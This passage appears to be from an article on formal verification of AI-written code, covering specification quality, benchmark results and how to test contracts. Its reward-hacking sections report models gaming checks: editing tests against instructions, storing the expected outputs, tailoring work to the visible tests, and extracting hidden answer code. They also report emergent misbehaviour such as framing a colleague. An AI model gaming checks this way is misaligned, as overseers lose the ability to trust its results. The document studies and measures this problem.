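The 6.8% is the best score when the AI is given only the description. It has to write correct code, a valid proof, and a specification that matches the one experts approved. GPT-5.5 wrote a matching specification for 57% of the problems.

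In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on earlier results for the LeetCode problems with an in-house system built on Claude Opus 4.7. The system divides each problem into parts, writes contracts, code and proofs for them in Dafny, and translates the result into Rust. Of 6,870 attempts at 687 problems, 535 (7.79%) passed every check. The best rate Xie and colleagues had reported for LeetCode problems was 5.51%, for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 had scored 1.88% with one attempt per problem and no special system.

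Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because their system could repair its proofs and the other models could not. Xie and colleagues have also revised their benchmark since then. They now report that GPT-5.5 scores about 7.0% on a slightly larger set of LeetCode problems, so the system's lead over that model has mostly disappeared.

Many of the in-house system's attempts failed at the last step, the benchmark's checks on the specification. Dafny verified every part of the program in 1,545 attempts, and 1,316 of those programs also passed hidden tests. Only 535 of the 1,316 passed the specification checks. In the rest, the specification did not match the approved one.

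The last two rows of the table come from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* by Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust code for customers. Their system translates the code and its contract into Lean, where the contract becomes one or more theorems. In October 2026, they reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from the benchmark's problems. This took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, but the AI could run Lean on drafts any number of times before submitting a proof.

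Feedback explains only part of the improvement. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts per problem, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. GPT-5.5 had solved fewer than half of a typical sample with a similar number of repairs. In another test on ten of the Lean theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried, while the newer Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest, where it proved eight.

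Opus 5.5 could have seen the benchmark's Verus proofs during training, since they had been public since May. Serbanuta and colleagues argue that this matters less for the Lean result, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. The model might still have remembered an invariant from a Verus proof, but it would have had to build the Lean proof itself. The claim also depends on the translation of the contracts into the form their system uses. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. AI agents reviewed 209 of the others, some twice, and found none that were wrong or weaker than the original contracts.

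If other groups can reproduce these results, proving that short programs meet a given contract has become cheap and routine, and the large gap between Lean and the other languages has nearly closed for problems of this size. But experts had already written and corrected the contracts, and every program was small enough for a programming competition. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well the results will carry over to their customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

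## What happens when an AI can pass the check without doing the job?

When a specification is too weak, some programs that pass the check won't do what the person wants, and their share tends to grow as the job gets harder.

Suppose 1% of an AI's attempts at a task are right and another 0.5% are wrong but pass the check. Out of 1,000 attempts, about ten are right and five are wrong but pass, so a third of the accepted programs are wrong. On a harder task, perhaps only 0.1% of attempts are right, while 0.5% are still wrong but pass. Then five in six of the accepted programs are wrong. If *r* is the chance that an attempt is right and *w* is the chance that it is wrong but passes, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

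*w* / (*r* + *w*).

| Right | Wrong but pass | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 98% |

Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one program passes, but it doesn't change these shares. The table keeps *w* the same as the task gets harder, which is a plausible assumption for some shortcuts. An AI that can read five tests can store the five expected answers, whether the task is to write a sorting function or a compiler.

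Training a model to pass the checker rewards correct and incorrect programs equally, as long as they pass. If training made both more likely by the same factor, a model that started in the 0.1% row could end up passing nearly every time, with five in six of its programs still wrong.

When a programmer is trying to do the job, a gap in the specification matters only if they make a mistake that it lets through. A programmer asked to sort a list would not return an empty one, even if the specification allowed it. An automated search can return any program that meets the specification, so a gap that did no harm while people wrote the code can matter a great deal once an AI searches or trains against the same specification. Scoring well on the check without doing the intended job is called *reward hacking*.

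### Tests that no correct program can pass

It can be hard to tell a shortcut from an ordinary mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks that a model could pass only by going against the request. They took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong. For example, a function should count two numbers in a certain range, but the altered test expects three. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input.

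The models could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the written request, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Here *r* in the calculation above is zero, so every accepted program is wrong.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The models had a full set of tools for SWE-bench and none for LiveCodeBench, so the two sets differ in more than difficulty. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

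Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3 | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

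The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions were also less effective on SWE-bench, where they lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored that performance, but they could still write special cases for the tests.

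These rates show what 2025 models did when they had no legitimate way to pass, not how often they cheated on solvable tasks. *ImpossibleBench* is still useful to people who write specifications, because real test suites also contain errors, and a model that reports a faulty test is more helpful than one that finds a way to satisfy it.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

More often, the tests agree with the request but cover too little of it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a different team from the one behind ALGOVERI, measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks. The smallest is a parser of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written description and a set of visible tests, mostly of one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features, as the description said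 real users would. They defined the gap as

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Nearly every agent came close to passing all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap was 43 to 48 points. The gap tended to be larger for weaker models, and it grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

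One task was to write a C compiler. During the search, an agent running OpenAI's Codex produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept whichever program scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table.

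Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the parts did not work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. A human programmer could have made the same mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. It counts a program as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers. The *SpecBench* gap is therefore better read as measuring how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause. Part of the gap comes from the hidden tests being harder.

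Improving the visible tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent can do the job but has had no reason to, and may make things worse when the job is too hard for it. The selection calculation is consistent with this, since a smaller *r* means that a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong.

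*AgentSWE* (2026) draws its visible and hidden cases from the same pool, which avoids the problem of harder hidden tests. It has coding agents improve other AI agents. The versions they selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In 14 of 25 runs, the coding agent tailored its work to the visible cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, recognised visible types of task by keyword and followed prepared instructions for each. On one benchmark, this raised the score on the visible cases by 59.4 points and lowered it on the hidden ones by 15.1.

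Tests that agents write for themselves offer little protection. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages and usually stop when their own tests pass. Of the stages that ended this way, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

Models also take shortcuts they don't need. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and has an AI judge decide whether a model used them. In one comparison, the judge found reward hacking in 50.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 71.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. When both models used the same agent software, the rates were 58.0% and 67.0%, so the software explains part of the difference. Flagged runs also had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores, but this is not independent confirmation because the judge had seen the hidden scores.

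Checks often have exploitable flaws. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked three leading models to look for ways to cheat on Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark, without showing them the checking code. The models found confirmed exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks. Because they were asked to cheat, the count doesn't measure how many tasks they would exploit unprompted. Some tasks had several exploits, so fixing one could leave others open.

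### One model, three scores

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

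| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule changes the estimate more than twentyfold. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

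### What else does a model learn from rewarded shortcuts?

A model that earns rewards by cheating on coding tasks may also start to behave badly elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit loopholes in the company's coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had no access to Anthropic's models or training details, so they repeated the experiment with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families.

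The researchers trained the models on programming problems whose checks had three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

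All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings, even though the prompt included a request not to. In the second version, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Among models trained on the documents, the highest average rate of misaligned behaviour across six evaluations was 12.8%, for a small Olmo model. Most of that came from one evaluation, about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65%. Cheating may not explain all of the increase, because the same model also drifted towards misbehaviour in the run with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model showed a clearer rise over its comparison run. For some models, training on the documents raised the average before they had earned any reward for cheating, which Golechha and colleagues say did not happen at Anthropic. In a further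 run that accidentally combined the two versions, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved significantly less than before.

The evidence that models learn the shortcuts training rewards is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they become worse in other ways. Differences in the models, the training or the evaluations may explain why Anthropic's results differ from those for the open models, but Golechha and colleagues could not tell which.

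### Shortcuts around a proof

A proof rules out the most common shortcut on tests, storing the expected answers, because a table of stored answers can't satisfy a contract that covers every possible input. But an AI could still weaken the contract or assume what it was supposed to prove. To prevent this, developers can insert the AI's code and proof into their own copy of the contract and reject any program that relies on unproved assumptions. Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on. Developers can also run the checker again on a machine the AI can't alter. For Lean, a separately written program can check the same proof, which guards against bugs in the first checker.

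Bursuc and colleagues screened the programs in their vericoding experiment for such tricks. When they later read a sample of the accepted programs, they found no further cheating, only trivial solutions to weak specifications. Their screening could not have caught these, because the programs met the specifications.

Weak specifications can also spoil training. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny programs. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the contract or used certain constructs that bypass the proof. On tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified after training.

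Tan then read the model's programs for five of these tasks and saw that they had become short and repetitive. One task, about packing cowbells, had a contract that required only a result of at least zero:

```dafny
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The program that always returns 0 meets the contract for every input, and the proof is valid. Another task was to calculate the area of a farm left after part of it was used for roads. The contract included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. Tan counts both as "specification hacking", but the first program is wrong, while the second gives the right answer if the contract is right. The second is a problem mainly for someone who wants the model to learn to write such functions. Dafny can partly prevent such calls with *ghost* functions, which may appear in a contract but not in the code that runs.

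Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how faithful each specification was, how much of the answer it gave away and how hard the task was. Filtering by these ratings removed about half of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark. In a new training run on the rest, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The lower reward than the first run's 0.581 suggests that weak or leaky specifications had inflated the first result, but the tasks in the new run were also harder and came from more sources. Tan read too few programs to estimate how much of the first result came from shortcuts.

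A model that writes its own specification can pass the check even more easily, by writing one that is true of every program. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write Dafny specifications for existing code, gives no reward for such specifications. Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies could receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might stop making serious attempts. However, the rule doesn't catch weak specifications such as "the result is at least zero", because they are not true of every program.

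### Can a proof replace trust in the author?

If a machine checks a program's proof, it should not matter who wrote the program. George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, a system from the 1990s, is built on this idea. The person who will run a program publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory it may use. The programmer supplies a proof that the program follows the policy, and a small checker confirms the proof before the program runs. If someone tampers with the program before the check, either the checker rejects it or the altered program still follows the policy.

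In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro applied the same reasoning to powerful AI. Checking a proof does not take great intelligence, even though finding it may, so people could use code from an AI that they neither understand nor trust. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader version that adds a mathematical model of the world, so that a proof can also cover the effects of an AI's actions.

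*Asking the Right Question* compares the person's task to checking Fermat's Last Theorem. Few people can follow the proof, but the statement is short. If someone writes the theorem in Lean and a machine accepts the proof, a reader only has to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem. According to the essay, this still requires understanding the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

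The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a program, unlike a theorem, runs on a real computer, where it can read files, send messages and use up time. A proof of correctness limits these actions only if the specification or the programming language does. An untrusted author may choose the worst behaviour the specification allows, so the specification has to rule out all unacceptable behaviour, even behaviour that no well-meaning programmer would choose.

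Suppose a company wants a program to sort its staff records by age and publish the names. The specification requires the list to run from youngest to oldest and to include everyone exactly once. The records also contain salaries. A program could meet the specification while ordering people of the same age by salary, so that anyone who knew the trick could tell which of them earns more.

One reply is to add the missing requirement. The company could require that changing the salaries never changes the published list. If *x* and *x′* are two sets of records that differ only in their salaries, the condition is

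*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x′*).

This compares two runs of the program, so it needs a different kind of statement from *S*(*x*, *y*), which describes one input and its output. A specifier can also limit how many steps the program may take. But each addition makes the statement longer and harder to check, and somebody has to think of it first.

Another reply is to limit what the program can do, instead of proving what it won't do. In Lean, an ordinary function from lists to lists can't open a file or use the network. An operating system can also run a program with no network access and stop it after a fixed time. These limits cover actions that the specifier never thought of, but they become part of the trusted base. They also can't stop the program from revealing salaries, because that information is in the output the company asked for.

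With Necula's approach, no one has to write a new specification for each program. A rule about memory can apply to thousands of programs, so it is worth having specialists examine it closely. Enforcing such a rule makes it safer to run code from an untrusted author, but a program that does nothing would also satisfy it. The user therefore needs separate evidence that the program does its job.

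## How can a specification be wrong, and how can it be tested?

A program verifier checks code against a contract, not against what the person intended, so a proof can be valid even when the contract is wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates several such mistakes with one small task. Given a sorted list and a number *k*, a program must return the leftmost position of *k*, counting from 0, or −1 if *k* is not in the list.

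| Mistake in the contract | What goes wrong | The contract is |
|---|---|---|
| The postcondition accepts any position of *k* | For *k* = 20 in [10,20,20,20,30], it accepts 3, but the leftmost position is 1 | Too weak |
| The postcondition requires a position where *k* occurs | For *k* = 24 in the same list, it rejects −1, the right answer | Too strong |
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | It excludes [10,20,20,20,30], so the program may return anything for that list | Too weak |
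| The precondition leaves out that the list is sorted | It includes [3,2,3], where the usual binary search fails to find 2 | Too strong |

A contract is too strong if its postcondition rejects acceptable outputs, and too weak if its precondition rejects inputs the program should handle. With the precondition in the last row, a verifier would reject a correct binary search but accept a slow program that checks every element.

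A contract can also rest on assumptions that contradict each other or the rules of arithmetic. Suppose a specifier adds the assumption that every whole number *n* has a whole-number square root, *r*² = *n*. No whole number has the square 2, so any statement follows from this assumption, including "this program sorts its input". The specifier will notice an impossible postcondition because the verifier rejects every program, but impossible assumptions can make it accept every program. The specifier can check for them by having the verifier try to prove `false`. A successful proof shows that there is a contradiction, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because the solver may have missed it.

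Finally, the contract may make a false assumption about the program's environment, such as that a network delivers every message exactly once. A program proved correct under that assumption can still fail when a real network drops or repeats a message.

Papers often use the words "sound" and "complete" for these errors, but in opposite senses. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing incorrect, while Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects nothing correct.

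### Testing a contract before any code exists

A specifier can test a contract with examples, much as a programmer tests code. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, describes a way to do this with nothing but a set *T* of inputs and right outputs. Let φ(*x*, *y*) mean that the contract accepts the output *y* for the input *x*. The contract has to accept every right pair:

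φ(*i*, *o*) holds for every (*i*, *o*) in *T*.

A program then alters the outputs, and the contract's score is the share of altered pairs that it rejects:

score = (altered pairs rejected) / (all altered pairs).

A contract that accepts everything would pass the requirement on right pairs but score 0.

Lahiri's main example is a contract that GPT-4 wrote for the task of finding the shared elements of two arrays. One of its two postconditions is the line below, in which `InArray(a, x)` means that `x` occurs in `a`.

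```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

One postcondition requires every number in the result to be in both arrays, and the other forbids repeats. The researchers who built the dataset had reviewed this contract and given it their top rating, "strong". But an empty list always satisfies it, because the contract never requires a shared number to appear in the result.

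One of the tests uses the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], whose shared elements are 4 and 5. The contract accepts [4,5] and rejects [6], as it should, but it also accepts [4] and [5]. The contract scored 0.6, meaning it accepted two in every five altered outputs. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` in the condition about `InArray` fixes this, because a number must then be in the result exactly when it is in both arrays.

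Lahiri's tool checks each pair by replacing the method's body with a few lines that fix the inputs at the test's values and set the result, for example to [4]. Dafny then tries to prove the postconditions. A failed proof doesn't always mean that a statement is false, but Lahiri considers it strong evidence here because Dafny has already proved the same contract for the right output, and the two proofs differ in only one value.

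The dataset has 153 contracts, and the tool could handle 64 of them. With a few exceptions, contracts the reviewers had rated strong scored above 0.66 and those rated weak scored below it. The exceptions included some overrated contracts. In one, the program should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but the contract only required a result at least that large. The tool also found mistakes in the tests. In one test, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct contract failed.

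The score depends on how the tool alters the outputs. Lahiri's tool flips true and false, adds or subtracts a small number, changes a character, or drops or inserts a list element. Dropping an element from [1,2,3] would expose a sorting contract that checks only the order. The flaw in a contract that compares sets instead of multisets would go unnoticed unless some test or alteration contained a repeated number. In his later article, Lahiri argues that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI actually make. A faithful contract does not always score 1, because an altered output can also be right. For the shared-elements task, [5,4] is as good an answer as [4,5].

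### Specifications that run

Testing a contract through a verifier works only if the solver can find the proofs. Another option is to turn the contract into an ordinary function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. For example, a condition on "every position *i* in the list" becomes a loop over the positions. Verus already had a tool that did this for simple specifications, and Agarwal and colleagues extended it to cover sets, multisets and conditions with several variables. They try a proof first and run the specification if the proof is inconclusive.

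They used this method to build a benchmark of 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site. An AI agent receives a problem in prose and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It does not write the program. The agent can run Verus on three sample tests, all of which the specification should accept. The final score depends on many hidden tests, of four kinds:

| Kind of test | The specification should | Average per task |
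|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept it | 80 |
| Invalid input | Reject it | 21 |
| Valid input with a right output | Accept the pair | 78 |
| Valid input with a wrong output | Reject the pair | 55 |

Many of the tests come from "hacks" on Codeforces, in which a contestant tries to break another contestant's solution by submitting a difficult input. If the site rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test of the precondition. Otherwise, the attacked program's output becomes a test of the postcondition, and the site's checker determines whether that output is correct. The wrong outputs are therefore mistakes that real programs made, unlike Lahiri's random alterations.

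A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test. Each agent had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task.

| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test that calls for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

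Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should have, but also accepted something they should have rejected. Checking them only against correct examples would not have revealed the error.

The three lowest-scoring models, all open-weight, often wrote specifications that did not compile, so their scores partly reflect trouble with the notation. Notation is not the only cause, since at least one model passed every test on at least 86% of the tasks. Some specifications left out a condition that the problem guaranteed for its inputs. Others accepted wrong answers, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor where the problem asked for pairs without one. On a problem about overlapping intervals, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected valid answers, while Opus wrote a simpler one that was correct.

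Asking an AI to review the specifications worked less well than running them. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge specifications it had written, and it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. The experiment does not show how a different model would have done as the judge.

These scores come from models available in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. The tasks are also short, self-contained competition problems with unusually precise descriptions. Codeforces supplied years of adversarial inputs for them, which a new project would not have. Even with those inputs, a specification that passes every test may be wrong on an untested input.

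### Catching bugs with incomplete specifications

A specification can be useful without being faithful. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had AI models write postconditions from methods' documentation. On Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, the postconditions distinguished the buggy code from the repaired code for 64 bugs, or about one in eight. For example, GPT-4 wrote several postconditions that caught a loss of precision in a mathematics library's method for reversing a line.

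Lahiri, who worked on the study, reports that Daikon, an older tool that infers likely conditions from a program's runs, had missed some of the bugs. The documentation described what the developers intended, so it could contradict the code.

The postconditions missed seven in eight bugs, so they would be a poor basis for accepting code that nobody reads. They can still help a team that reviews and tests its code, because each one that fails points to a possible fault. The more often the postconditions are wrong, the more time the team loses to false alarms. For up to 75% of the real-world functions, at least one of ten attempts produced a postcondition that was consistent with the existing tests.

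### Comparing prose, code and contract

Even without test cases, an AI's outputs can be checked against each other. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an AI should deliver a prose description, a contract and the code together. The system then compares each pair in both directions.

| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Contract | Dafny proves that the code meets the contract |
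| Contract | Code | An AI writes new code from the contract, and the system compares its outputs with the original's |
| Prose | Contract | An AI writes a new contract from the prose, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the original |
| Contract | Prose | An AI describes the contract, and an AI compares the descriptions |
| Prose | Code | An AI writes new code from the prose, and the system compares outputs |
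| Code | Prose | An AI describes the code, and an AI compares the descriptions |

The system accepts the three only if all six checks succeed. Writing new code from the contract is meant to expose contracts that are too weak. For example, a contract for finding the largest number might require only that the result be at least zero. An AI that saw only this contract would probably write a different program. Sun and colleagues also replaced the function's name with `foo` so that the AI could not infer the function's purpose from its name.

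In a test with GPT-4 on textbook Dafny programs, the system accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the wrong ones prepared to fool it. It also found six wrong programs in an existing collection written by people.

This approach can miss errors in a specification. An AI that sees only "the output is in order" may guess that the task is sorting and write a correct sort, so the weak contract passes that check. Proving the two contracts equivalent is a stricter test, but it relies on the AI writing a better contract the second time. Sun and colleagues also assume that the prose is precise enough to determine a single right output for every input. If it is ambiguous, the AI may choose the same unintended reading every time, and all six checks could pass.

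### Accepted by the verifier, with little to prove

Papers and products often report the share of programs that a verifier accepts. *Verified but Vacuous*, by Vempaty and colleagues, shows that this figure can mean little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system in which an AI writes a Dafny program from a prose request and then translates it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on HumanEval.

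Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved that they would finish and would not read past the end of a list, but it had proved nothing about their results. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that did not use any definition from the separate specification file, and only 1.9% had one that did. The share whose postcondition used such a definition was similar on two harder benchmarks, at 2.7% and 2.3%.

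Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing tie does not by itself show that a contract is empty. For a program that doubles a number, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` is complete and needs no outside definition, but it would fail their check. A postcondition that used an always-true definition would pass. The 94.7% is therefore better evidence of the problem than the 1.9%. The result is also weak evidence of what the model could have done, because the example in its prompt had no postcondition. This is why Vempaty and colleagues blame the measure rather than the earlier system.

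In their own, stricter system, every part of a program has to have a postcondition tied to the specification. They then ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests:

| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications probably caused some of these failures, but Vempaty and colleagues did not trace each one to its cause. Other possible causes are the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that ran the tests, a time limit or a wrong test.

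### When the surroundings differ from the specification

Most of these experiments involve functions that take an input and return an output. Larger systems also use networks, disks and memory, and their proofs depend on assumptions about all three. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. The systems were IronFleet and Verdi, which keep copies of the same data on several servers, and Chapar, a distributed database.

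They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols (the complex rules that keep the servers in agreement), although the researchers specifically looked there. Comparable systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the part they covered.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
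| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the surroundings:

- Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request. A request that arrived in pieces crashed the server.
- Chapar sent updates by UDP, a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages, but its algorithm assumed a reliable network. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old.
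- Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
- A function that Verdi's developers had proved correct ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use.

One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. A client may repeat a request if it gets no reply. IronFleet's code recognised repeats and carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check for repeats, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because programs that use such a system generally rely on the property.

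The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. An assertion was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever a post about it did, but it mistakenly checked for the post again. The assertion ran only if the post existed, so it always passed.

Fonseca and colleagues then built tools to find such errors. *Negative testing* deliberately breaks a verified program, for example by removing a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the broken program still passes, the specification may be too weak. This is mutation testing with a verifier in place of a test suite, and it needs a working program. Another tool tests assumptions about the program's environment by repeating and reordering network messages, interrupting disk writes and returning false error reports. Together, the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

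The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how common each kind is elsewhere. But an AI that writes verified code would face the same difficulty, because its proof would hold only for the network that the specification describes.

### Can one AI write both the specification and the code?

Vibe coders are unlikely to write contracts, but the AI could write them too. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*. They wrote 400 short tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each task, a model received a prose description, wrote a specification, and then had to write code that met it without changing the specification.

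For each task, the researchers had also listed the requirements that a specification should contain, and they did not show the list to the models. A solver checked whether the model's specification implied each requirement. For preconditions, it instead checked whether the listed requirement implied the model's precondition, so that a model got no credit for excluding valid inputs.

On average across four models and the four languages, the verifier accepted 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% were both accepted and had a specification that covered every requirement. So the scorer found something missing from the specification for nearly four in ten of the accepted programs. In one Python task, the function should return one value if a flag is true and another if it is false, but the specification covered only the true case.

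When DeepSeek V3.2 could use the verifier's messages to repair its C programs, the number accepted rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also covered every requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

Asking the models to list the requirements before writing the specification raised average coverage from 72% to 78%. But the share of programs that passed verification fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, apparently because the fuller specifications were harder to prove. An AI that writes its own specification is therefore more likely to get its code accepted if it leaves requirements out. Combining the list with repairs worked best, and with both, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded fully on 65.5% of the tasks.

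The automatic scorer may have been too strict. In one Rust task, a model described the removal of a list's last element in a single equation, which received credit for two of three requirements. A later version split the equation into two conditions that together appear to mean the same thing, and it received full credit. Qian and colleagues also had to settle details that some descriptions left open, so a few specifications may have lost credit for following a different but reasonable reading.

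A specification can omit requirements, or it can contain the same mistake as the code. Suppose a request has two possible readings, and an AI chooses the wrong one 10% of the time but makes no other errors. If it wrote the specification and the code separately, and its choices were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. The verifier would reject the other 18% because the code wouldn't match the specification. Only about 1.2% of the accepted programs would be wrong. If the AI wrote the code from its own specification, both would follow the same reading, and 10% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

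The choices made in writing a specification and its code are rarely independent. In Lahiri's dataset, one task was to remove every number that occurs more than once. GPT-4 wrote a contract that required keeping one copy of each number, along with code that did so, and Dafny accepted them. Using a different model for the code might not have helped, since keeping one copy is the more common reading of "remove duplicates".

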